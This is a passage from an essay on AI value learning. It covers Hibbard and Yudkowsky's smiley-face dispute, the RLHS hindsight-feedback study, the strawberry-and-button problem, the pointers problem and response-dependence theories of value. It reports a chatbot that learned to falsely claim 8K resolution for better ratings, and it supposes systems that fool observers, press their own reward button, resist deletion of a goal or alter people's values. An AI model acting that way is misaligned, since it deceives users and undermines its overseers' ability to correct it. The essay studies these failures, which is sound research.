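The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether a machine built to Hibbard's design would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

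In an email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. Any computer can detect that two image files differ. But if the training examples contrast human smiles with dogs, boats and cars, they fit both the concept "human smile" and a broader concept that includes smileys. The images don't show which concept the trainers had in mind, and more computing power doesn't supply that information.

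Hibbard (2006) replied that people learn one another's classifications all the time, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn them too if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. By then he no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness, and he referred Yudkowsky to a 2004 paper that proposed two learning processes. One process learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and receives reward when people agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and receives reward when the first process detects happiness.

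Hibbard's point about classification looks stronger now than it did in 2006, since current language models can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But Yudkowsky had another objection that does not depend on the machine confusing the two. In his essay *Magical Categories*, he supposes that Hibbard succeeds in giving a machine exactly the human concept of a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies. Under the 2004 design, it could mass-produce things that resemble programmers agreeing with it. In the survey example, this is equivalent to influencing the answers becoming easier than improving lives.

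Hibbard could avoid this objection by measuring something deeper than expressions, and in June 2006 he moved towards doing so. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, asked why the machine wouldn't just find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that the goal was long-term life satisfaction. He said most people would not think someone in permanent ecstasy had it, because they look for love, meaningful work, an active life and curious conversation, and the machine would apply the same standard. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions. This answer is sensible, but it brings people's stated wishes back into a proposal that originally relied on their facial expressions.

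Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually conceded a different error: a machine built to his design would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, though he called it moot. The error he admitted is in some ways harder to fix than the one Yudkowsky described. A wired-up face shows happiness that isn't there, which a better measure could detect. But people whom a machine has altered to be content with very little may be sincerely satisfied, and even a perfect measure of satisfaction would give them the highest score.

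### Letting present people judge future outcomes

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) tried to repair the proposal. He no longer expected anyone to write down what people value, and cited as evidence experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it.

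His new design has two stages. The first-stage system only observes, and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second-stage system acts. To evaluate a possible future, it has the model of each person as she is now explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard uses models of people as they are now because, if the system asked each person as she would be in that future, it could raise its score by altering her.

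Suppose the system can either shorten Ana's working week or put a euphoric drug in her water. She would rate the shorter week at 0.7 both now and after living with it. She would rate the drugged life at 0.1 today, but at 1.0 once she was on the drug. The system would drug her if it used her future ratings, but shorten her week if it used her present ones.

Hibbard then averages the ratings across people, using a formula in which a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts more than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Anyone who has died counts as 0, so the system can't improve the average by killing dissatisfied people. He also wants the system to relearn people's values periodically, arguing that nobody today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. Relearning weakens the protection against the system altering people's values, because some of the changes it learns may be ones it caused.

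This design differs greatly from one that recognises smiles. Hibbard prefers subjective ratings to objective measures of wellbeing, which he says would depend on rules and other people's judgements and so could be ambiguous or corrupt. A preferentist could accept most of that, but the outcome position still differs in how it divides the work between people and the system. Voters in an election have to predict what each policy will do and decide whether they would like the result, whereas in Hibbard's design the system makes the predictions and people only judge the results. These people are simulated, so the scheme depends on how accurately the system has modelled them. Hibbard also says that his equations are too large for any computer in this universe to solve exactly.

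### Feedback in hindsight

A version of this division of labour runs on existing computers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that give advice. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rating a chatbot's shopping advice has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence the guess. *RLHS* shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

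A small calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and one model has only a 20% chance of having it. A suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and gives it a good rating. Simulated outcomes that use the true chance give the purchase an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is worse than buying nothing. Immediate ratings therefore reward the exaggeration, while hindsight ratings penalize it. This can work even with an imperfect simulator, because the chatbot's sales talk doesn't affect the simulator's predictions.

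The researchers trained Llama models on simulated shopping, restaurant and course-advice conversations. A larger Llama model stood in for the human evaluators and simulated the outcomes. The researchers measured "true utility", which was −1 if the customer bought something that didn't meet her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought something suitable, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. In the shopping task, as training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. With hindsight feedback, ratings and true utility rose together.

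They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about three products. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep it or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
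|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

As the first row shows, people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The training also seems to have carried over to other tasks. On the question-answering part of a benchmark that tests for made-up claims, the model scored 0.41 before training, 0.38 after training on the shopping task with immediate feedback, and 0.52 after training on the same task with hindsight feedback.

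This is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know its outcome, at least when the outcome is a plain fact about a product. The experiment also favoured the method in other ways. The researchers gave participants their requirements, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and the outcome came within minutes. The effects of advice about a career or a marriage may take decades to emerge, and a simulator would have to predict them all. The mathematical analysis by Liang and colleagues also holds the user's preferences fixed, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that persuades the user to be happy with the wrong television.

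## The case for treating the data as evidence of something else

A nurse takes a child's temperature to find out whether he is ill. If she dips the thermometer in cold water, it shows a lower temperature, but the child is no better. On the evidential reading, a system should likewise pursue what its data are evidence of. The chatbot that invented 8K resolution pursued good ratings instead of what those ratings were evidence of.

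Treating the data as evidence is attractive because it allows for anyone's mistakes. A rater can misjudge an answer and a survey can miss unhappiness, but the system should still be guided by how good the answer was or how unhappy people are. But designers can give a machine only the data, and it is difficult to get the machine to pursue what the data is evidence of.

### Goals as hypotheses

The 2001 proposal by Yudkowsky that a system treat its goals as hypotheses is an early version of this position. He calls the approach external reference semantics, and the thing that the hypotheses are about Friendliness. He compares three ways for a system to represent such a goal:

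- It can pursue whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- It can pursue a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests without violating anyone's wishes. Rewriting the description no longer helps, but the system will also resist improvements. If it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one, it predicts that the deletion would leave only two of the three fulfilled, so it prevents the deletion.
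- It can pursue the thing that the description approximates. A correction from the programmers is then useful information, as a better map is to someone crossing a city.

In Yudkowsky's example, the system initially assigns a 90% probability to an action being Friendly. If the action is Friendly, the programmer approves 80% of the time and objects by mistake 0.01% of the time. If it isn't, she objects 90% of the time and approves by mistake 1% of the time. In either case, she says nothing the rest of the time. By Bayes' rule, her approval raises the probability to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.001), or 99.86%, while her objection lowers it to about 0.1%. Even her silence raises it, to 95.24%, because she comments more often on unfriendly actions.

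The system also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If it has a 50% chance of picking the right goal by itself and a 90% chance if it asks them, cutting them off would make it less likely to pick the right goal. The assistance game gives a machine a similar reason to ask questions, but there the target is the person's own reward. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers provide evidence about the right goal and can be mistaken about it.

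At first, the system's only grounds for thinking these witnesses reliable are that the programmers told it so. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular, though he thinks it does no harm if the programmers really are reliable. His more serious warning is about systems that only appear to have external reference. Suppose a system raises the number attached to "fulfil requests" whenever someone types approval, and nothing else ties that number to the world. Its real goal is then probably typed approval, even if its designers call the number a "probability".

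### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's later strawberry example shows how hard it is to avoid that failure. It appears in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article in an online encyclopedia to which he contributed much of the material on AI. Designers want a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person puts objects on the pedestal, and an observer presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the system will supply the objects itself. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

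1. A farm grows a strawberry.
2. The first person carries it to the pedestal.
3. The strawberry is on the pedestal.
4. The observer sees it.
5. She judges that it is a strawberry.
6. She presses the button.

The designers care about the strawberry on the pedestal, but the system receives only button presses and webcam images. If it learned a goal about the images, it could succeed by holding a photograph in front of the webcam, as Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out. If it learned a goal about the observer's judgement, it could make a realistic plastic strawberry. If it learned a goal about the button, it could build a small robot to press it.

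The labels themselves favour the wrong goals. Suppose the designers collect 1,000 labels. In 20 cases the observer took a convincing fake for a strawberry, and in 5 her hand slipped. (In Arbital's version she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry.)

| Concept | Labels it predicts correctly | Labels it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 975 | 20 fakes and 5 slips |
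| The observer thinks there is one | 995 | 5 slips |
| The button was pressed | 1,000 | None |

Concepts nearer the button fit the data better because each step in the chain is affected by everything before it. Strawberries usually cause the observer to judge that there is a strawberry, so a concept about her judgement captures most facts about strawberries as well as her mistakes. A concept about strawberries cannot account for mistakes that occur later in the chain.

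A preference for simple concepts favours "strawberry" instead, since it is easier to define than "whatever this woman takes for a strawberry". Suppose the learning procedure chooses the concept that needs the fewest binary digits in total, both to define it and to record which labels don't fit it. For 1,000 labels, recording the errors takes about 170 digits for "strawberry" and 45 for the observer's judgement. The procedure therefore chooses "strawberry" only if the observer's judgement takes at least 125 more digits to define. With 10,000 labels and the same error rates, the difference must be over 1,200 digits. A system that talks to the observer every day will already have a detailed model of her and needs few extra digits to refer to it.

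Even if the designers cut open every object and remove the fakes and the labeling mistakes, all three concepts predict every remaining label, so the data can't show which one is intended. The training images left the same ambiguity between smiles and smileys.

The system can also predict all 1,000 labels while keeping strawberries as its goal if it models the labelling as a separate process, in which strawberries, good fakes and banana peels usually lead to a press. Yudkowsky's earlier system was supposed to treat its programmers' remarks this way. But the system still needs a way to identify which part of the model is the goal. Accuracy in predicting the labels can't identify it, because the whole model produces the predictions.

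Letting the system run experiments makes the problem worse. If it is uncertain whether plastic strawberries count, it can put one on the pedestal, and the observer will mistake it for a real one and press the button. Adding a supervisor with an override button would not help, because the supervisor could be fooled too. Early tests may not reveal the problem, because a system that knows about fruit but not about people can't yet form the concept of the observer's judgement.

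### The pointers problem

The strawberry example assumes that the system could form the concept its designers have in mind. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, dropped this assumption in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*, which applies even to an ideally rational person. She has a causal model of the world, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. She observes a few of the variables directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most of them are latent variables, which she has to infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. She chooses the action *a* that maximises

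E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *X* stands for all the variables in her model, *u* is her utility function, and do(*a*) means she carries out action *a*. The expression is the average utility her model predicts if she does so. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

An AI that is trying to help her has a different model, with variables *Y*. It can't apply *u* directly to *Y*, because *u* takes her variables as inputs. For each of her variables that matters, the AI has to find which function of *Y*, if any, matches that variable. The pointers problem is to find these matches and to say what makes one correct.

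Maximising a person's own estimate of their utility can go wrong when they don't know everything that matters to them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds include a genocide in an obscure country, but the person notices it only when a picture includes a news report of mass graves, so the AI concludes that they want to keep mass graves out of the news.

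Another shortcut is to describe the AI's possible actions and have the person rank them. This works if her model of the world predicts their effects correctly, but a medieval farmer's model had no variables for the effects of genetic engineering. The AI will predict poorly if it uses her model, but if it uses its own, her utility function may be undefined. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, and believing that they are isn't enough for her, but nothing in an accurate model corresponds to them.

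Watching what she does would not solve the problem. Suppose her utility is the sum of the happiness of eight billion people. When she decides whether to help a neighbour, only the neighbour's term changes, so she doesn't need to add up the rest. She would make the same choices even if she gave no weight to the happiness of strangers she can't affect.

In a follow-up from January 2021, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski separated several problems that people had been discussing under the same name:

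- Amplified values: people can't evaluate whole futures, so someone has to define what it would mean for them to judge better than they do.
- Compressed pointers: designers can't write out human values, so they need a small amount of information that directs a system towards all of them.
- Identifiability: many sets of values may fit the same behaviour.
- Ontology mismatch: the system may divide up the world differently from people, so their values don't apply directly to its model. Demski considers this Wentworth's main subject.
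- Manipulation: even a system that has solved the other problems may find it easier to change people's values than to satisfy them.

Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with the example of depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models each of those problems in detail but has no variable for depression. If people ask it to reduce depression, it must not respond by convincing them that they are cured.

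Wentworth suggests translating the human model into the AI's as faithfully as possible. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists. He would start from people's own point of view. People can ask whether the AI's estimates track depression as they understand it, even if the AI has no such concept. They might decide that the AI tracks it better than they do, as they might trust a psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. Demski adds that the estimates must track the truth, not people's opinions, or the AI will try to fool them. His proposal lets people judge the AI's methods without having to judge every result. This is an improvement, but a persuasive enough AI could win their trust without deserving it.

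### Diamonds after a change of physics

A goal about diamonds can also fail, even though diamonds seem to avoid these difficulties by having a precise definition that has little to do with human psychology. In Soares's version of the example, a system adopts a better theory of physics and can no longer find the carbon atoms that its goal mentions. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent with the same goal and unlimited computing power that cannot give up the old physics, because it considers only universes made of indivisible atoms.

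When experiments reveal atomic nuclei and quantum effects, the agent has to explain them with atoms alone. Its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and affects the diamonds around us only as a side effect.

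A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody had a candidate formula for it. One idea is to search each new model for something with the right structure, such as units that each bind to four similar units, as carbon atoms do in diamond. Another is to define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The problem could also arise long before any discovery in physics, if a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

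A commenter on the article objects that the difficulty comes from the example, because nobody seriously proposes to write a goal into a particular model of physics by hand. He argues that a system that learned what a programmer is from its observations could use the same method again when its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust automatically. This is a strong objection, since chemists went on talking about gold after the discovery of the nucleus without anyone having to give them a formula. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. His objection moves that problem to the learning process, where the strawberry example shows how easily a system can learn the wrong concept.

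### Staying close, asking, and barring the observer

Arbital considers several remedies for the strawberry problem. One is conservatism, in which the system stays as close as possible to events labeled positive. If the person in training always bought strawberries at one supermarket, the system goes to the same supermarket and buys the same brand. Conservatism rules out the robot, since no robot pressed the button in training. It may not rule out plastic strawberries, because 20 fakes are among the positive examples. It also limits the system's usefulness. A hospital would want a new treatment from an AI, and one that closely resembles the old treatments may be no better.

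Under ambiguity identification, the system detects that several concepts fit its data and asks people which one they meant. It has to describe the possibilities in words or detailed pictures, because people would press the button if shown an actual plastic strawberry. A question such as "Would a plastic copy count?" is easy to answer. Getting a useful answer is harder if the possibilities differ in ways people cannot follow, or if the system words its questions to get the answers that are easiest to satisfy. The system also has to know whom to ask. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same change of physics could leave it unable to identify either diamonds or programmers.

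A more direct remedy is to forbid the system from using its model of the observer. It would have to learn a simple relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and could not explain a button press by the observer's beliefs or by pressure on the button. Arbital warns that the system might still learn a very complicated property of objects, involving their gloss, shape and colour, that amounts to "would fool this observer". To prevent this, designers could limit how complicated the strawberry concept may become once it works well, or require the system to keep everything it knows about the observer in one place. Arbital suggests this might be feasible, but a limit that works on a weak system may fail on a more capable one. For a concept such as "delicious", a ban on using the taster's psychology may also remove what the designers want the system to learn.

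### Natural abstractions

A natural abstraction is a concept that many kinds of mind would form because of how the world is organised. "Tree" is a good candidate because, as Wentworth notes, even an alien could see that studying one tree teaches it about others. The hope is that human concepts are mostly natural abstractions, in which case a capable AI will probably have them too.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a result about when this kind of agreement is certain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas in a sealed container. They may use different latent variables to explain what they see, but each variable has to account for everything the two regions have in common. Once Alice knows the value of her variable, looking at one region tells her nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell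 call this condition mediation.

Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable contains enough information to work out hers, whatever variable he uses. Under the theorem, she can be sure of this exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either region alone is enough to work out its value. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent, because either region reveals it and the regions are almost independent once it is known.

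To prove this, suppose first that Alice can read her variable off each region separately. Its value is then something the regions have in common, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so his must determine hers. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable can be computed from any variable Bob could use. He could use the complete state of one region, which accounts for everything that region shares with the other, so hers must be computable from that region alone. The same goes for the other region.

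The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the winner, meaning whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same winner. The average uncertainty about one batch's winner after seeing the other batch is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows only the coin's bias can work out the winner with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. An agent who thinks in terms of winners can therefore communicate with one who thinks in terms of bias.

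Such a guarantee would be very useful for the pointers problem, because it holds for any internal concepts the AI has that meet the conditions. But Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and it is far from obvious that fairness or dignity is one. The agents must also agree in their predictions about the two parts of the world, while designers want an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. The theorem shows that the AI's variables contain the information, but people still have to find it.

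The observer's belief that she sees a strawberry may be about as natural a concept as the strawberry itself, since either her words or her button press would usually reveal it. Natural abstractions may ensure that a capable system has the concept "strawberry", but it will probably also have the concept of her belief, and naturalness does not determine which of the two the labels stand for.

Other work in this area is also still mostly theoretical. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) treats concepts rather like books in a library. In the analogy used by *Condensation and relevance*, a card catalogue shows which books to fetch for a particular situation. The promised result, as *Elementary condensation* summarises it, is that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises research on natural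 latents for having too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely. That seems fair, since examples such as temperature and biased coins are very different from most things people value.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues questioned how researchers had measured this similarity, because larger models can score higher partly by chance, for instance because they have more layers to compare. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger's team corrected the scores by comparing them with scores for randomly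 shuffled data. The trend towards greater overall similarity then largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both put strawberries next to raspberries without agreeing on how far either fruit is from a tractor.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match across many layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. An untrained model has learned nothing about the world, so much of the similarity between models must come from their shared design.

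*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures across models do not settle what a representation is about, and it raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If some part of a model becomes active for strawberries and also for convincing fakes, it could represent "strawberry" and be mistaken about the fakes, or it could correctly represent "strawberry or convincing fake". Both interpretations would remain possible even if many models had exactly the same structure.

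### Extending a concept to new cases

All these remedies assume that the right concept has a definite boundary. Arbital argues that even "carbon" doesn't always have one. Once a diamond-making agent knows about neutrons, it discovers carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Its original goal didn't mention neutrons, so it has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. A jeweller judging by appearance might accept it, but someone choosing a ring to wear every day might not, because carbon-14 is radioactive. Chemistry can describe how the two kinds of carbon differ, but whether the differences matter depends on what people want diamonds for.

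Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. Someone who has only thought about whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, including a smaller frontal cortex and a capacity for empathy, but not recursive language. She may know all the facts about chimpanzee brains and still not know how much she should care about chimpanzees. A programmer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions to suit a new model settles that question, perhaps without noticing.

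Defenders of the evidential reading can reply that most cases are clear. A plastic strawberry is not a strawberry under any sensible extension of the word, and a system that understood this would avoid many failures. They can also propose that the system ask people about borderline cases. But these people would be deciding where the boundary goes, so their answers would not be evidence of an existing boundary.

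Demski extends this with a new version of the ghost example. Suppose a community tries to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. Then its members learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep all their values and drop the explanation, or keep only the values that never depended on ghosts, such as pleasure and dancing. They could also try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI might correctly predict their first reaction, but they might not trust that reaction themselves, and might want to think more carefully before the AI acts on it.

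## The case that value concepts depend on a perceiver

For a concept like "delicious", human responses seem to be part of what a system has to learn, and not just evidence about it. If everyone who tries a soup in good conditions hates it, it would be odd to insist that the soup is delicious and they are all mistaken. By contrast, a plastic strawberry is not a strawberry, however many people it fools. Philosophers have detailed theories of concepts like "delicious", which make it possible to say how many of our value concepts are of this kind and what a designer can learn about them from people's responses.

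### Functions with two places

Yudkowsky's essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, on the site Read the Sequences, opens with old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumes that the monster must find her attractive because she obviously has soft skin instead of slimy scales. Attractiveness is a function of both the woman and whoever is looking at her, but the artist treats it as a function of the woman alone. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to asking whether a building is on the left or right side of the road without asking which way the traveller is going.

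He then shows how to get back to a function of one thing, using a technique programmers call currying. Addition takes two numbers, but if we fix one of them as 2, we get a function that adds 2 to any number. If we fix Fred as the admirer, we likewise get a function of the woman alone, which depends on things like her skin and clothing. If we fix the monster as the admirer, we get a different function. The woman might score 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, while a slime mould might score 3 on the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on all of these scores. A description of Fred's function doesn't have to mention Fred, and another man might use the same function.

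A concept can therefore depend on a perceiver and still have an exact specification, which is useful to a designer. Suppose Ana's enjoyment of a soup with *c* chillies is 10 − 2 × |*c* − 3| and Ben's is 10 − 2*c*, so Ana likes three chillies best and Ben prefers none.

| Chillies | Ana's enjoyment | Ben's enjoyment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
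| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

A system that knows who gave each rating can learn both functions. If the designers throw away the names, the ratings look like facts about soup. The average rating is then the same for every soup with up to three chillies, even though Ana and Ben each have a preference between any two of them.

Developers repeat Fred's mistake when they train an ordinary reward model on pooled comparisons, because the model receives the answer to score but not the judge's identity. Naming Ana would solve this problem for her soup, but her tastes may change, and the designer would still have to decide whether the system should follow the change.

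### Response-dependence

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, for concepts that depend on our concepts of people's responses in specified conditions. Theories of value of this kind fill in a schema:

*x* is valuable if and only if subjects *S* would respond to *x* with *R* in conditions *C*.

Colour is the usual model. A tomato is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. But a statement of this form can be true even when people's responses don't determine whether a thing has the property. A tile is square if and only if it would look square to normal people with a good view of it, but nobody thinks that looking square makes it square. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, uses Crispin Wright's terms to explain that our judgements reflect which things are square but help to determine which things are red. In Plato's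 *Euthyphro*, Socrates similarly asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

One test is whether someone could know that the statement is true just by understanding the words. For this test, we have to specify the conditions *C* independently, because if *C* means "whatever conditions let people judge correctly", the statement is trivial for any concept. "Square" fails, because it takes experience to learn that eyesight is reliable about shapes in good light. "Ripe" also fails, since people had to discover which smells and colours go with ripe fruit. "Red" plausibly passes, and "delicious" seems closer to "red". Someone who agreed that Ana enjoys a soup whenever she is hungry and healthy, but wondered whether it was delicious to her, would probably have misunderstood the word.

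In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium of three papers, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) each filled in the schema for value. Lewis's version is that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In the summary of a later reprint, Lewis (1999) lists five questions that this leaves open: what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. He answers the first by saying that we value what we desire to desire. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. For Lewis, the ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing as fully as we can.

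A designer has to answer similar questions. She chooses whether to count a click or a considered judgement as a response, whose responses to collect, what those people will rate, and how much time and information they get. She also has to decide what happens if people change. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if we had been different, but admits it comes "too close for comfort".

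Michael Smith's paper on moral rightness starts from a puzzle. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to come with some motivation to act, and motivation requires desire, which is a different state from belief. Smith resolves the puzzle by analysing rightness in terms of desire. An act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. Someone who believes that helping is right therefore believes that such deliberation would make her want to help, and if she feels no inclination to help, she is to that extent irrational.

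This makes morality very different from taste. If two people disagree about whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock, Smith thinks they can happily put it down to taste. He makes the same point about the people who defended Leningrad in the Second World War. They loved their city because they had grown up there, so it would have been absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. But someone who fights for justice thinks justice merits her devotion. If she came to believe that only her upbringing explained her devotion, she could say only that she dislikes a person who cares nothing for justice, not that he is making a mistake.

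Smith therefore needs principles that would move any rational creature. He accepts that if there are none, every claim that an act is right is strictly speaking false, unless we revise the concept. Lewis doubted that an appeal to rationality helps. In a passage that Smith quotes, Lewis says that classifying the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality is juggling terms. Smith and Lewis disagree about whether people who reasoned perfectly would end up wanting the same things. If such people would want different things, the schema leaves open whose wants determine what is valuable. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories of this type.

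In the symposium, Johnston proposed that something is a value if and only if substantive reason is on the side of valuing it. He later doubted that many of our concepts are concepts of dispositions. Pettit (2005) explains this doubt in *Response-Dependence Theories*. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but this is hard to treat as a causal explanation if being red just is being disposed to look red. Pettit describes a rival theory on which "red" stands for a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light. On this theory, we learned which property the word stands for through our responses, but they are not part of the property.

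A curry, a plum and a slice of fresh bread all please certain people, but they probably share no chemical property that sets them apart from unpleasant food. This counts against the rival theory that "delicious" stands for such a property. If it did, an AI designer could use a person's reactions to find the property and then stop asking that person. The theory also depends on speakers trying to pick out the same objective property and discounting some of their own impressions in order to agree. People do this with colours, but they are usually content to disagree about food.

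### Causing a response and meriting one

In a 1985 paper, John McDowell compared values with colours in reply to J. L. Mackie, who had argued that objective values would be very strange because they would be features of the world that we would somehow be required to pursue. According to McDowell, we can't understand what redness is without referring to how things look to creatures with senses like ours, yet some things really are red and people can be wrong about which. He argued that values could be real in the same way.

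McDowell (2006) restates a limit of the comparison between values and colours in *Response to Dan López de Sa*. A red thing only has to produce a certain experience in us, whereas with values the responses are "not merely elicited but merited". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* illustrates the difference with jokes. A dispositional theory counts a joke as funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions, while a fitting-attitude theory counts it as funny if amusement is the fitting response. Both theories explain "funny" in terms of amusement, but only the fitting-attitude theory allows that normal people in standard conditions might laugh at something that isn't funny.

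Defenders of the fitting-attitude theory have to say which reasons for a response count. An employee may have a good reason to find her manager's joke amusing, since he decides on her promotion, but that doesn't make the joke funnier. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. Annotators paid for agreeing with one another also have the wrong kind of reason for their ratings, and the ratings won't show which annotators acted on it.

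The theory may also be circular. W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that to admire something is partly to think it good, so anyone who defines "good" as "worthy of admiration" is using the word she wants to define. Some philosophers answer that emotions such as amusement don't contain any thought about value. McDowell and David Wiggins accept the circle but argue that the theory is still informative, because it shows how our responses and our values fit together. That may well be enough for someone who already understands both, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to write the concept into a machine, because her definition would contain the word "merited", which she would also have to specify.

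*Values vs. secondary qualities* (López de Sa, 2006) argues that McDowell's position can be interpreted in two ways. One interpretation vindicates realism about values but gives Mackie no adequate answer, while the other answers Mackie but puts realism in doubt. McDowell replies that values only have to move people who are able to recognise them. On his view, values would still exist if we all became blind to them, just as colours would still exist if our eyes stopped responding to wavelengths of light. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to apply. To collect responses from the right people, a designer would have to know who can recognise values, and she could hardly know that without already knowing something about what is valuable.

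### What responses can supply

Researchers working on value learning do not seem to have applied response-dependence to their subject by name. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls the discussion of AI in metaethics relatively underdeveloped, and mostly considers whether future AI systems could have an ethics of their own. The case below is therefore inferred from two separate literatures, and critics have not yet had a chance to test it.

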